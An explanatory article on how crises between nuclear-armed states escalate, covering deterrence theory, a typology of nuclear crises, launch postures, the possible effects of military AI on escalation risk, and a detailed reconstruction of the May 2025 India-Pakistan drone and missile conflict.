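# Crisis escalation between nuclear-armed states in the age of military AI and drones

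## How can a crisis between nuclear-armed states turn into nuclear war?

A crisis escalates when a confrontation between states grows more violent or spreads to new places or targets. When both states have nuclear weapons, escalation can end in nuclear war, which is why soldiers, diplomats and scholars have studied it since the early Cold War. Nine states now have them: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that these states together held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use.

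No crisis between nuclear-armed states has ended in a nuclear strike, but some have involved heavy fighting, and the means of fighting have changed. India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days in May 2025. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has used drones to attack bombers that are part of Russia's nuclear force. Armed forces also use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, find targets and suggest plans. People disagree about whether any of this makes nuclear war more likely, and all sides argue using concepts from the Cold War.

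### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means using a threat to keep someone from acting. *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis*, a primer from the Washington think tank Stimson Center, describes two forms. Deterrence by denial means persuading an attacker that the attack will fail, for instance because air defences will shoot the aircraft down. Deterrence by punishment means persuading the attacker that the harm from retaliation will outweigh any gain from the attack. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on punishment because no existing defence can reliably stop a large missile attack.

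A state's threat to punish an attacker depends on its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Missile submarines and truck-mounted missiles provide this capability because they are hard to find. If both sides have a secure second-strike capability, neither can escape retaliation by striking first. The result is strategic stability, in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons.

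The incentive to strike first can return in two ways. A small or exposed arsenal might not survive an attack, so its owner feels pressure to "use them or lose them", while a stronger opponent may be tempted to destroy it to limit the damage from any war. Such an attack is a form of counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's military forces, including its nuclear forces, with nuclear or conventional weapons. But a state whose arsenal is safe from attack may also want to use nuclear weapons first. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that a government losing a conventional war might use a nuclear weapon to halt the enemy's offensive or force a settlement.

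Strategic stability also allows a great deal of violence. The political scientist Glenn Snyder pointed out in the 1960s that the more firmly nuclear weapons rule out all-out war, the safer smaller conflicts look to those who might start them. This is called the stability-instability paradox, and India and Pakistan are the usual example. In *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, Yusuf and Zeb (2026) count May 2025 as the sixth militarized crisis between the two countries since their 1998 nuclear tests.

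Most Pakistani experts dislike the label. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from the two countries for the British American Security Information Council, a London think tank. She explains that Pakistan threatens nuclear use against a large conventional attack in order to leave no room for limited war, whereas the paradox assumes that such room exists. The two countries' declared policies are consistent with this objection. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan, as the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* describes it, aims to deter threats at every level of conflict. Six crises have passed without a nuclear strike, but this can't settle the matter, because one would expect the same record whether leaders felt safe enough to fight or were frightened enough to stop.

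### Three kinds of escalation

McClafferty follows standard usage in calling a change in intensity or scope escalation only if it crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers important. These thresholds are subjective, and the two sides may not share them. In 1995 NATO planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for a strike on an air-defence site in Bosnia simply because the missiles suited the job, but Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles in the campaign as a major escalation.

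Escalation is deliberate when a government intends it. In the First World War, Germany let its submarines sink merchant ships without restriction, hoping to cripple the British war economy. German leaders knew this might bring the United States into the war, which it did.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but does not realize that it is crossing an adversary's threshold. In the autumn of 1950, United Nations forces under American command pushed north through Korea towards the Chinese border. Officials in Washington had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would enter the war. Beijing had tried to signal that it would, but too subtly. Chinese troops attacked, and the war continued for more than two years.

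Accidental escalation results from an error, a malfunction or an unauthorized act. On 24 August 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its long bombing campaign against British cities.

Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. Threats can deter a deliberate step, but they don't stop a state from crossing a threshold it has failed to notice. Preventing that requires better information, through clearer red lines, better intelligence about what the opponent fears, and a working telephone line. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, training and strict procedures. These remedies can conflict. A government that puts its forces on alert to deter an attack gives them more chances to have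 an accident, and a government that goes out of its way to reassure its opponent may look unwilling to fight. Real episodes also combine different kinds of escalation, as in 1940, when a navigation error led within a day to a deliberate reprisal.

History has few examples of wars that broke out without policymakers' authorization, according to CNAS (2024), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That should ease the common fear that a collision at sea will drag two great powers into war, but it is less reassuring about how wars escalate once they have started. In Korea in 1950, Washington badly misjudged Beijing when it authorized the advance that provoked China to intervene, and Beijing's intervention was also fully authorized.

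### Four kinds of crisis

Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, proposed that in some crises nuclear use is so remote that leaders can almost ignore it, that in others the possibility affects every move, and that two variables distinguish these kinds of crisis. Scholars had long disagreed over which description was right, as if all nuclear crises worked alike.

One variable is the incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Bell and Macdonald look for a large gap between the two arsenals, a military posture built around early nuclear use, and leaders who believe that going first would bring an advantage. They require that belief because leaders will not act on an incentive they do not perceive.

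The other is controllability, meaning how far leaders themselves decide each step of escalation. It is high when command institutions are robust, red lines are clear to both sides, nuclear forces are well away from the conventional fighting, and the two governments can talk. Even a highly controllable crisis could cross the nuclear threshold if leaders deliberately chose each step.

Combining high and low values of each variable gives four types:

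| Type of crisis | Incentive for first use | Controllability | Risk of nuclear use, and its source | Example in Bell and Macdonald |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Low | High | Lowest | Doklam, India and China, 2017 |
| Staircase | High | High | Moderate, from deliberate first use | Kargil, India and Pakistan, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Low | Low | Moderate, from loss of control | Cuba, United States and Soviet Union, 1962 |
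| Firestorm | High | Low | Highest, from both sources | A future United States–North Korea crisis |

The deciding factor also depends on the type of crisis. In a stability-instability crisis, the side with stronger conventional forces should prevail, and nuclear threats have little effect because nobody believes them. In a brinkmanship crisis, the side more willing to run a shared risk of disaster has the advantage. In a firestorm, the nuclear balance matters most, and there may be hardly any time to signal.

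The Kargil war is an example of a staircase crisis. In May 1999 Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan. Pakistan relied on the threat of early nuclear use to make up for its weaker army, and American intelligence believed that Pakistan's army was readying nuclear missiles. Yet Pakistan's main red line was clear, and India respected it. The Indian government ordered its air force and army to stay on their own side of the Line of Control, even though this meant heavier casualties. The fighting stayed in a small area far from nuclear bases, the two armies had a hotline, and outside governments carried messages. Pakistan withdrew in July under American pressure, when it was close to conventional defeat.

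The Cuban missile crisis was much harder to control. Official messages between Washington and Moscow took six hours to deliver. The commander of a Soviet submarine under attack from American depth charges ordered his crew to ready nuclear torpedoes that the Americans did not suspect were aboard. When an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear-tipped missiles that their pilots had authority to fire. On this reading, neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had good reason to start a nuclear war, and the danger came from events they did not control.

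Brendan Green and Austin Long accept the general idea but dispute the treatment of Cuba. In *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019), an exchange of letters with Bell and Macdonald, they argue that the United States did have a military incentive to strike first. Soviet bombers were at low readiness, the Soviet Union had few long-range missiles, and American intelligence knew where the launchers were. Carl Kaysen, a White House official who had helped to sketch such an attack in 1961, later recalled that "we had a highly confident first strike." If that is right, Cuba was closer to the firestorm model than Bell and Macdonald allow. Both pairs cite a 1961 briefing in which Kennedy's generals told him that some Soviet weapons would reach the United States whatever he did. Bell and Macdonald take this to mean that striking first offered no meaningful protection. Green and Long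 answer that a first strike need not be perfect to be tempting, given that the Soviet Union would have suffered vastly more.

Green and Long also want to merge the staircase and stability-instability types. They argue that political reasons to use a nuclear weapon always exist between nuclear-armed states but stay dormant until something goes very wrong on the battlefield. If they are right, nobody can classify a crisis as "low incentive" in advance, because a rout could raise the incentive within days.

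This objection has some force in South Asia. Bell and Macdonald class the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan as a staircase crisis, while McClafferty classes the two countries' May 2025 crisis as stability-instability, even though Pakistan had not given up its threat to use nuclear weapons first. Her classification rests on what each side perceived, and she reports that her Indian and Pakistani interviewees disagreed about how low the incentive for first use was. Scholars with open archives and decades of hindsight can't agree on how to classify the Cuban missile crisis, so a defence minister is unlikely to know which type of crisis is under way. The model is more useful for asking whether a new weapon or piece of software gives anyone a reason to use nuclear weapons first, and whether it takes decisions away from leaders.

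### Alert levels, launch authority and distance

The answers to those questions depend largely on arrangements that governments make years before a crisis. The most consequential is how fast a state can launch. Under a launch-on-warning posture, leaders may order a nuclear launch after their sensors detect an attack but before it lands. SIPRI lists Russia and the United States as the states with this posture. Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 ballistic missile warheads were on high alert in January 2026. Nearly all were Russian or American, with smaller numbers in France and the United Kingdom.

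States adopt this posture because they fear losing their missiles on the ground. A single missile can carry several warheads that fly to separate targets, so one launch could destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos. A state that relies on silos therefore wants to launch its missiles before the attack arrives. But its leaders may then have only minutes to judge whether a warning is real, and a false alarm that would do little harm if they had more time could start a war.

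China and India have long taken the opposite approach. Both promise to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack, though India's declaration has some exceptions, and both have traditionally stored warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. The storage matters at least as much as the promise, which an opponent may doubt. A crew cannot fire a warhead that is in a depot, and fetching it takes hours, during which someone can discover a mistake. This delay may be shrinking. Kristensen and Korda think China had perhaps as many as 34 warheads with operational forces by January 2026, and that India may have begun to put a few on a single submarine. China is also building an early-warning system. These are outside estimates, as Kristensen and Korda acknowledge. Governments have grown more secretive, and New START, the last treaty that produced official figures on American and Russian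 deployments, expired in February 2026.

States also differ in who may order a nuclear launch. According to SIPRI, one leader can decide alone in the United States, Russia and France. China may require the approval of a collective body. Sole authority saves time, which suits a launch-on-warning posture, but it leaves nobody able to overrule the leader's misjudgement. Delegating authority down the chain of command creates a different problem. Bell and Macdonald describe Pakistan's arrangements in 1999 as delegative. These arrangements made the threat of nuclear use more believable to India, because an invasion could not easily cut the weapons off from someone able to fire them. For the same reason, they raised the risk of a launch that the leadership did not want.

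India and Pakistan are so close that missiles fired between them would reach their targets within minutes, according to the Stimson Center. Even a fast and accurate warning system would therefore leave leaders little time to think. Neighbours do have a reason for restraint that distant rivals lack, because radioactive fallout may drift back over the border. Nobody knows how much this would influence a leader who believed that missiles had already been launched.

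### Drones, missiles and software

Writers on this subject often group drones, long-range missiles and AI together as "emerging technology", which causes much confusion. A drone is an uncrewed aircraft. Some drones carry cameras or bombs and return to be used again. Others are built to crash into their target. These include loitering munitions, which wait over an area until they or their operators find a target, then dive into it. The Israeli-made Harop, which India reportedly used in May 2025, is a loitering munition. Cheaper one-way drones fly straight to coordinates entered before take-off.

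None of this requires AI. Many drones have a human pilot who steers them by radio for the whole flight. Others fly a programmed route without a pilot, following fixed instructions. More autonomous drones use software to recognize a target that an operator has chosen and to steer through the last stretch, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. A fully autonomous weapon would search for, select and attack targets with no further human action. So you cannot tell from a report of a drone strike alone whether AI was involved.

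Long-range conventional missiles are mainly of two types. A cruise missile flies through the air under power, like a small aircraft. Examples are the French SCALP and the Indo-Russian BrahMos, both reportedly fired by India in 2025. A rocket launches a ballistic missile upwards, and the warhead then falls along an arc, much faster than a cruise missile flies. Missiles, drones and glide bombs all count as standoff weapons if the attacker can release them from beyond the reach of the target's defences. Some missiles, but few drones, are dual-capable, meaning they can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. A radar operator watching one approach cannot tell which it is carrying. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all field dual-capable missiles, according to Kristensen and Korda.

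Military AI mostly runs on computers on the ground. A decision-support system is software that informs or advises a human commander, and SIPRI distinguishes three functions. A descriptive system might merge radar tracks, satellite images and intercepted messages into one map. A predictive system estimates what comes next, such as where a missile will land or which units are about to move. A prescriptive system proposes or ranks courses of action. SIPRI cautions that even a purely descriptive display can steer a commander towards an escalatory conclusion through what it leaves out or how it words an alert. An opponent's willingness to fight is harder to predict than a missile's point of impact, which is determined by physics. Better software would not remove all of the difficulty, because leaders often do not know what they will do until the moment comes.

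### Where AI can enter

SIPRI identifies three areas where AI could affect the risk of nuclear escalation. The most obvious is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which includes the people, sensors, links and procedures that detect an attack and transmit a launch decision. Kristensen and Korda judge that AI already contributes to many NC3 systems. Because these systems are highly secret, analysts can only assume that AI is used mainly for supporting tasks, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and that it has no role in targeting or authorizing launches.

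AI could also go into the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

AI could also contribute to nuclear escalation through intelligence, targeting, cyber and conventional strike systems that have no formal nuclear role. SIPRI considers this area underexplored. Nuclear and conventional forces often share satellites, bases and command links, which is known as entanglement, so an attack on one may hit the other. SIPRI gives the example of a state that uses AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a satellite system serving both kinds of force. The attacker may want only to blind the enemy's army, but the victim loses part of what it needs for nuclear retaliation and may respond as if that had been the aim. This would be inadvertent escalation of the same kind as in 1950, and it could happen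 without AI being used in any nuclear weapon system.

Non-nuclear AI can affect both of Bell and Macdonald's variables, the incentive to use nuclear weapons first and the controllability of the crisis. Software that helps conventional forces find mobile missiles or submarines gives the owner of those weapons a reason to fire before losing them. It may do so even if it works poorly, as long as the owner believes it works. A crisis also becomes harder to control if decision-support systems speed up the fighting, or if officers accept flawed outputs without enough scrutiny, a habit called automation bias. SIPRI bases these arguments mainly on reasoning about how such systems and militaries behave, so they are hypotheses, and no one has yet measured the size of the risk.

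According to SIPRI, just over half of the nuclear-armed states have explicitly said that they intend to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A president could honour that pledge and still order a launch based on an assessment of the situation that software in the conventional forces had produced.

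## What happened when India and Pakistan exchanged drones and missiles in May 2025?

The fighting between India and Pakistan from 7 to 10 May 2025 is the fullest example so far of two nuclear-armed states using drones and long-range conventional missiles against each other. It is hard to reconstruct because both governments declared victory and made claims they have not backed up. In *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), the political scientist Christopher Clary checked official statements against debris, videos and satellite images. He finished less than three weeks after the ceasefire, and later disclosures have made parts of his account out of date, but it is still a good guide to who hit what.

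The May 2025 conflict was the first in which India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India, and each country sent drones to do damage on the other's territory. The Belfer Center cites estimates that India had about 180 nuclear warheads at the time and Pakistan about 170. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died in the four days of fighting.

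### From Pahalgam to the first strikes

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at a meadow popular with tourists near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Many witnesses said the attackers had singled out Hindu men. The Resistance Front, an offshoot of the Pakistan-based militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack and later withdrew the claim. India blamed Pakistan's government, which denied involvement and called the attack a "false flag" operation. India had published little evidence, but Clary notes that most foreign governments accepted the accusation because of Pakistan's long record of supporting such groups.

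Pakistan offered to take part in a joint investigation, and India refused. Former Indian officials told McClafferty that they distrust such offers because India handed over evidence after the 2008 Mumbai attacks and, in their view, Pakistan did nothing meaningful with it. Pakistanis took the refusal as a sign that India feared scrutiny. India therefore dates the crisis from 22 April and regards everything it did afterwards as a response, while Pakistan dates it from 7 May, when Indian missiles crossed the border.

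India and Pakistan took diplomatic steps in the two weeks in between. India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers of the Indus basin and had stayed in force through every earlier crisis. Pakistan replied that it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war.

Shortly after 1 am on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Seven were in or near Kashmir, and the Indian Army appears to have attacked them with guided artillery and munitions delivered by drone. The other two, at Muridke and Bahawalpur, were in the Pakistani heartland of Punjab, where India had not struck so deeply since the 1971 war. Indian newspapers reported that SCALP cruise missiles and HAMMER glide bombs hit these two sites, and debris in Pakistan suggests that India also fired BrahMos cruise missiles.

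India chose no military targets that night and called the strikes "non-escalatory". It claimed to have killed more than 100 terrorists, while Pakistan said 40 civilians had died. Clary doubts the Indian figure because Pakistan had expected an attack and been evacuating likely targets. He reads the strikes mainly as a message that no part of Pakistan was out of reach.

### The air battle of 7 May

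Pakistani forces fired on the Indian aircraft taking part. According to the Belfer Center, more than 40 Pakistani fighters faced more than 80 Indian aircraft, with both sides using live data from radar planes and firing long-range missiles.

Pakistan claims to have shot down six Indian jets. Clary found supporting evidence for up to four. Washington Post reporters located three crash sites in India and identified two of the wrecks as a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, French-built types that Pakistan does not fly. A video of an alleged fourth site circulated later. At first, India said only that losses are part of combat and that its pilots were home. Shaza Arif of the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies in Islamabad, writing in *Escalation and Restraint*, says India later acknowledged losses indirectly, without giving a number. Debris confirms that Pakistan fired Chinese PL-15 air-to-air missiles,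 but missiles fired from the ground, or even Indian fire, may have brought down the aircraft instead.

India's restraint may have contributed to these losses. A larger campaign would have begun by suppressing Pakistan's air defences, but that would have meant killing Pakistani soldiers on the first night, which India wanted to avoid. This restraint also gave the Indian Air Force a strong reason to go after the radars if the fighting continued.

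The fighting could have stopped on 7 May. India had hit its targets, and Pakistan had shown that it could inflict losses on India in response. Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that this was not enough to deter another attack. Arif describes Pakistan's response that day as restrained because Pakistan shot only at the attacking jets, and from its own airspace.

Meanwhile, the ceasefire that had mostly held since 2021 along the Line of Control in Kashmir collapsed. Troops fired small arms, mortars and artillery at each other and at nearby villages, though neither army tried to take ground. Although drones and missiles drew the most attention and mattered most politically, this fire killed more than 50 people, quite possibly most of those who died in the conflict.

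### The drone raids that Pakistan denied

On the night of 7 May, Pakistan appears to have sent drones against targets across northern and western India. India named fifteen places that it said were targeted. The raids continued the next night, and by 9 May India was reporting several hundred attacks. Indian newspapers later said most of the drones were crude and may have served to clutter radars and reveal where air defences were, with surveillance and attack drones hidden among them.

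Pakistan's military spokesmen repeatedly denied carrying out any such raids until the final night of the fighting. The evidence against the denial is strong but incomplete. Videos, eyewitness accounts and debris show that Indian forces fired guns and missiles at something on both nights. But Clary found no images of drone wreckage taken in India on the mornings of 8 or 9 May.

India responded on the morning of 8 May by sending Israeli-made Harpy and Harop loitering munitions against air-defence radars in several parts of Pakistan. It said it had acted "in the same domain, with the same intensity as Pakistan", and claimed to have neutralized a radar in Lahore. Pakistan acknowledged that one attack had wounded four soldiers and partly damaged equipment.

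Pakistanis who believed their government thought there had been no Pakistani raids, so to them India had attacked again without provocation. The chief military spokesman said that India had "lost the plot". Some members of the Pakistani elite complained in private that their government should have hit back the night before, although it apparently had done so. Even Pakistanis who suspected that it had could see a mismatch, because the raids had targeted comparatively small Indian cities, while India's response reached Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest cities.

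Pakistan's denial that it had sent drones can't have misled its own commanders about why India was striking, because they knew whether they had sent any. It misled the public, and may have added to the pressure on Pakistan's leaders to take larger, more visible action. No one has shown that this pressure changed their decision.

The two sides still disagree about who began the drone phase. Around the conflict's first anniversary, Arif wrote that India turned to drones after Pakistan had forced the Indian air force to stop flying, and that Pakistan responded with its own. McClafferty found a similar Pakistani account, in which the absence of any attack on 8 May is evidence of restraint.

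### Why the radars mattered

India and Pakistan exchanged drones again on the night of 8 May, and Pakistan's wave may have been somewhat larger this time. India said it had launched armed drones at four air-defence sites and destroyed a radar, and Pakistan claimed to have shot down 48 Indian drones between that evening and midday on 9 May. Much less evidence has surfaced for this round than for the morning of 8 May.

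India could present its strikes on Pakistani radars as a measured reply, because radars are plainly military targets and attacking them need not kill many people. But air forces also destroy radars to prepare for a bigger attack, and each radar Pakistan lost left it less able to threaten Indian aircraft and missiles. Harpy and Harop drones can home in on radar signals, so the crews of the remaining radars had reason to switch them off some of the time, which would have left further gaps in coverage. Clary thinks the loss of radars and the pressure to switch others off may both have helped India on the night of 9 May.

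Indian commanders spoke afterwards of an "escalation control mechanism" behind their choice of targets. Clary connects this with the strategist Thomas Schelling's argument that limited violence coerces an opponent mainly by making him expect more. The opponent must also believe that he can still prevent further violence by stopping. The strikes on radars conveyed the threat clearly but gave Pakistan little assurance that stopping would end the attacks. Pakistan could not tell from a burning radar whether India was finished or was preparing for the next night, and it might lose more radars while waiting to find out. We don't know how much this influenced Pakistan's leaders, because little has been revealed about their deliberations.

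### The night of 9–10 May

On the evening of 9 May, Pakistan's military spokesman rejected calls for de-escalation and said that Pakistan would respond to India at a time of its own choosing. Within hours both sides were firing missiles at air bases. The published times conflict. Times below are in Indian time, which is half an hour ahead of Pakistan's.

| Event | Clary | McClafferty |
|---|---|---|
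| India intercepts a suspected Pakistani Fatah-II ballistic missile near Sirsa | Shortly after midnight | Around midnight |
| Pakistani missiles start to reach Indian air bases | After 1:40 am, according to Indian officials | No time given |
| India starts its missile strikes on Pakistani bases | No time given | 1:40 am |
| Pakistan's spokesman accuses India of firing six missiles | About 2:15 am | Not listed |
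| India hits Nur Khan airbase | About 3:00 am | About 2:30 am |
| News breaks of a meeting of Pakistan's National Command Authority | 8:00 am | 8:00 am |

Some of the disagreement over timing is probably due to clerical error. McClafferty cites Clary and an Indian study for the start of India's strikes at 1:40, but Clary's paper gives 1:40 as the time when Indian officials said they had begun to notice Pakistani missiles. For Nur Khan, both give 2:30, but Clary uses Pakistani time and McClafferty uses Indian time.

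The order of the strikes bears on who moved from drones to missiles that night. Clary's timings suggest that Pakistani ballistic missiles were in the air before Indian missiles hit Nur Khan. McClafferty lists Pakistan's main operation after the Indian strike, which makes it look like a reply. Neither sequence is certain, because the evidence for the early Pakistani launches comes largely from Indian officials and newspapers. India's explanation for its strike doesn't depend on the Pakistani missiles. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, said that India had decided to strike "where it would hurt" after relentless drone attacks. Clary doubts that either government could have been sure that night whose turn it was to retaliate.

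Pakistan's spokesman said that India had fired six missiles that night and that all six had come down in India, five of them on the city of Amritsar. No evidence supports this. Clary suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own missile launches, or that it may have picked up signs of a coming Indian attack and misread them. The second possibility is more troubling because it would mean that, about 45 minutes before missiles hit Nur Khan, Pakistan's military was already misjudging what India had fired.

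India struck at least eleven sites, including seven air bases from Nur Khan in the north to Bholari in the south, three radar sites, and a command or drone facility at Murid. India used decoy drones, Harop loitering munitions, BrahMos and SCALP cruise missiles, and Israeli-designed rockets. Commercial satellite images confirm damage at most of the air bases, though Clary knew of no images showing hits at Rafiqui air base or the three radar sites. Bombs cratered runways at Sargodha and Rahim Yar Khan, and by 11 May repairs were visible at Sargodha. The weapons analyst Jeffrey Lewis judged that the bases had suffered some damage but could still operate.

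Pakistan attacked with larger drones than before, including the Turkish-designed Yiha-III, and with Fatah-I and Fatah-II ballistic missiles. It claimed major damage at 15 air bases. Arif writes of 26 sites, including batteries of India's Russian-made S-400 air-defence system at Adampur and Bhuj. India admitted limited damage at four places. Clary found no picture of a disabled S-400 and no clear image of serious damage at any Indian base.

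That absence is stronger evidence about the missiles than about the drones. The Yiha-III's warhead is at most a tenth the size of a BrahMos warhead, so satellite images might not show a hit. A Fatah missile carries far more explosive. If several had struck air bases, satellites would probably have recorded the damage, so most or all of them seem to have missed or been stopped by Indian defences.

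### Nur Khan and the National Command Authority

Nur Khan airbase lies in the Chaklala military cantonment near Rawalpindi, close enough to Islamabad, the capital, that the explosions woke people there. The Strategic Plans Division, the military organization that runs Pakistan's nuclear planning, has its offices in the same cantonment, more than a kilometre from the base.

Clary accepts that India knew how sensitive the area was, but he sees a large difference between striking within a few kilometres of nuclear offices and trying to hit them. The weapons' accuracy supports his view, since a cruise missile that can hit a single hangar is unlikely to miss by a kilometre. But the same accuracy could alarm Pakistan, because it showed that India could hit those offices later if it chose to.

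McClafferty considers the strike on Nur Khan the most serious risk of inadvertent escalation in the crisis, because Pakistan could have taken it as a sign that India could "decapitate" its nuclear command, meaning kill or cut off the people who would order retaliation. Former Indian officers told her that India had not meant to attack nuclear facilities, but one of them also said that hitting a target so close to a nuclear site was "in a sense a message" about India's reach. These statements are compatible. India wanted Pakistan to feel exposed without fearing the loss of its deterrent, and the danger was that India could not control how exposed Pakistan felt. An Indian television report claimed that intercepted communications showed Pakistani fears for the command system after the strikes, but this is thin evidence because it came from Indian intelligence through Indian media.

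The missiles also created ambiguity. Arif describes the BrahMos as dual-capable and warns that an opponent might mistake its use for a nuclear attack. McClafferty adds that some of the bases India struck had nuclear-capable aircraft or missiles on them or nearby, which is a clear case of entanglement.

At 7:30 am Pakistani time on 10 May, Reuters reported, citing Pakistan's military, that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees decisions to use nuclear weapons. By 10:30 the defence minister was denying that a meeting had been scheduled. Clary thinks the announcement may have been the most overt nuclear signal of the conflict, which had fewer such signals than many earlier crises. He thinks Pakistan's leaders probably wanted more time to work on a ceasefire, and that the announcement may have sped up American diplomacy. Both explanations treat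 the announcement as bargaining rather than preparation to launch, but the published record doesn't show what Pakistan intended.

American officials were alarmed before the strike on Nur Khan, although some newspapers later attributed their fears to it. Several hours before the strike, around 9 pm Pakistani time on 9 May, Vice President J. D. Vance called India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and warned that the conflict might escalate dramatically. CNN reported that new intelligence had prompted the call. Clary suggests that the United States may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles, or some change in the readiness of its nuclear forces. The Wall Street Journal reported instead that the intelligence concerned an Indian BrahMos launch. If nuclear readiness did change, it did so before any public mention of the National Command Authority.

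### The Kirana Hills account

Soon after the fighting, a rumour spread that India had deliberately bombed the Kirana Hills, a site near Sargodha with links to Pakistan's nuclear programme. The evidence consisted of unclear videos, at least one of them from another conflict, and false social-media stories about radiation leaks. The Indian Air Force denied carrying out such a strike, and nothing published since supports the claim of a deliberate attack.

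There is now a serious possibility that an Indian munition hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills by accident. In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, a former Chief of Defence Staff of India, said that a Harop had searched for radars near Sargodha, failed to find one, and come down on the hills when its fuel ran out (*Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuke facility*, The New Indian Express, 2026). *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (IANS, via Prokerala, 2026) is more cautious, saying that the munition "may have inadvertently hit" one of the hills. The explanation is one retired officer's account, and neither report mentions physical evidence or a date for the impact.

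Retired Major General Dhruv Katoch accepted in the IANS report that India had not meant to hit the hills, but said the impact was very accurate, which is hard to reconcile with a drone that had run out of fuel. He also said the United States took an interest only after this incident. Given Vance's call, this can be true only if the Harop came down before the evening of 9 May. The former diplomat K. P. Fabian pointed out that Pakistan might have seen the drone's path as a deliberate plan to attack a nuclear site.

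If Chauhan is right, this is the clearest accident of the conflict, and it would change one of McClafferty's findings. Writing five months before he spoke, she described accidental escalation as a serious risk that had not materialized, citing an Indian BrahMos launched by mistake in peacetime in 2022. A weapon coming down by mistake on a nuclear-linked site during a battle is worse. It does not appear to have provoked a separate Pakistani response, so it would count as an accident that did not cause escalation. It would not have required a sophisticated malfunction, because a loitering munition that finds no target has to come down somewhere, and India was sending these drones to look for radars close to a sensitive site.

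### Did the two governments keep control?

McClafferty concluded from her 30 interviews that both sides escalated mainly on purpose. India chose to strike deep inside Punjab and later to hit air bases. Pakistan chose to attack military sites across the international border, which both countries had left alone in earlier nuclear crises. People on each side believed their own country had acted with restraint and kept the crisis under control.

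India and Pakistan drew incompatible lessons from the crisis. India believes it punished Pakistan with conventional force and made it back down without triggering a nuclear response, while Pakistan believes it matched India and showed that there is no room for such punishment. One interviewee called this mismatch "one of the most alarming elements" of the crisis, because it encourages both countries to take larger risks next time. McClafferty sees signs of a drift towards brinkmanship, where the main danger is loss of control.

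These interviews are good evidence of what each country's policy community came to believe, but weaker evidence of how much control existed. People who have served a government have reasons to describe its conduct as deliberate, and a former officer speaking months later cannot tell us what the leadership feared in the early hours of 10 May.

Clary, working from events rather than interviews, reached a similar but less reassuring conclusion. Both governments calibrated their attacks, and neither took a step far larger than it had intended. But each was sometimes surprised by the other, and probably saw some of the other's replies as escalation. The two studies are consistent if each government controlled its own actions reasonably well but was much worse at judging how the other would interpret them.

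The limited damage in India also makes the exchange look more controlled than it may have been. Pakistan seems to have intended its last attacks to do real harm, and they did little largely because Indian defences worked or the missiles missed. If one Fatah missile had killed many people at an Indian base, Modi's government would have faced a very different choice on the morning of 10 May. Pakistan appears to have agreed to pursue a ceasefire before it could have known how little its missiles had achieved, and believing that they had succeeded may have made it easier to stop.

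### What AI did, as opposed to drones

Little of this fighting needed AI. Even seeking out a radar by its signals dates from the Cold War. Some outside observers think Pakistan did well on 7 May because data links closely connected its ground radars and airborne sensors to its fighters, but those links are not AI either.

The only use of AI that McClafferty describes is making deepfakes, including fabricated clips of Indian officials apologizing to Pakistan and of Pakistani leaders conceding defeat. These were a small part of the false reports that spread on both sides. One or both militaries may also have used AI to sort intelligence or merge radar tracks, but such software leaves no wreckage for investigators to photograph, and neither McClafferty nor Clary was studying it. The conflict therefore provides a good deal of evidence about drones and missiles, but almost none about whether decision-support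 systems make a crisis more dangerous.

AI may play a larger role in a future conflict between India and Pakistan. Arif thinks its use is highly likely and fears that it will shorten the time for decisions. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan capable of intercepting any drones sent from Afghanistan, India* (2026) reported in November that Pakistan's military spokesman said the military was adopting AI to counter new threats.

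### Since the ceasefire

The clearest change in doctrine concerns conventional force. Two days after the fighting ended, Modi announced that India would answer any terrorist attack on its own terms, would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail", and would treat governments that sponsor terrorism like the terrorists themselves. Indian officials call this policy the "new normal", and Pakistan rejects it. McClafferty warns of a commitment trap, in which leaders lose support if they don't keep such public promises. One of her interviewees expected the next confrontation to start at the level of escalation the two countries had reached when they stopped on 10 May.

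India has also signed a deal with France for 114 Rafale fighters. Arif calls it the country's largest ever military purchase and thinks the May conflict influenced it. That would fit Clary's expectation that each side would spend on fixing whatever had gone wrong.

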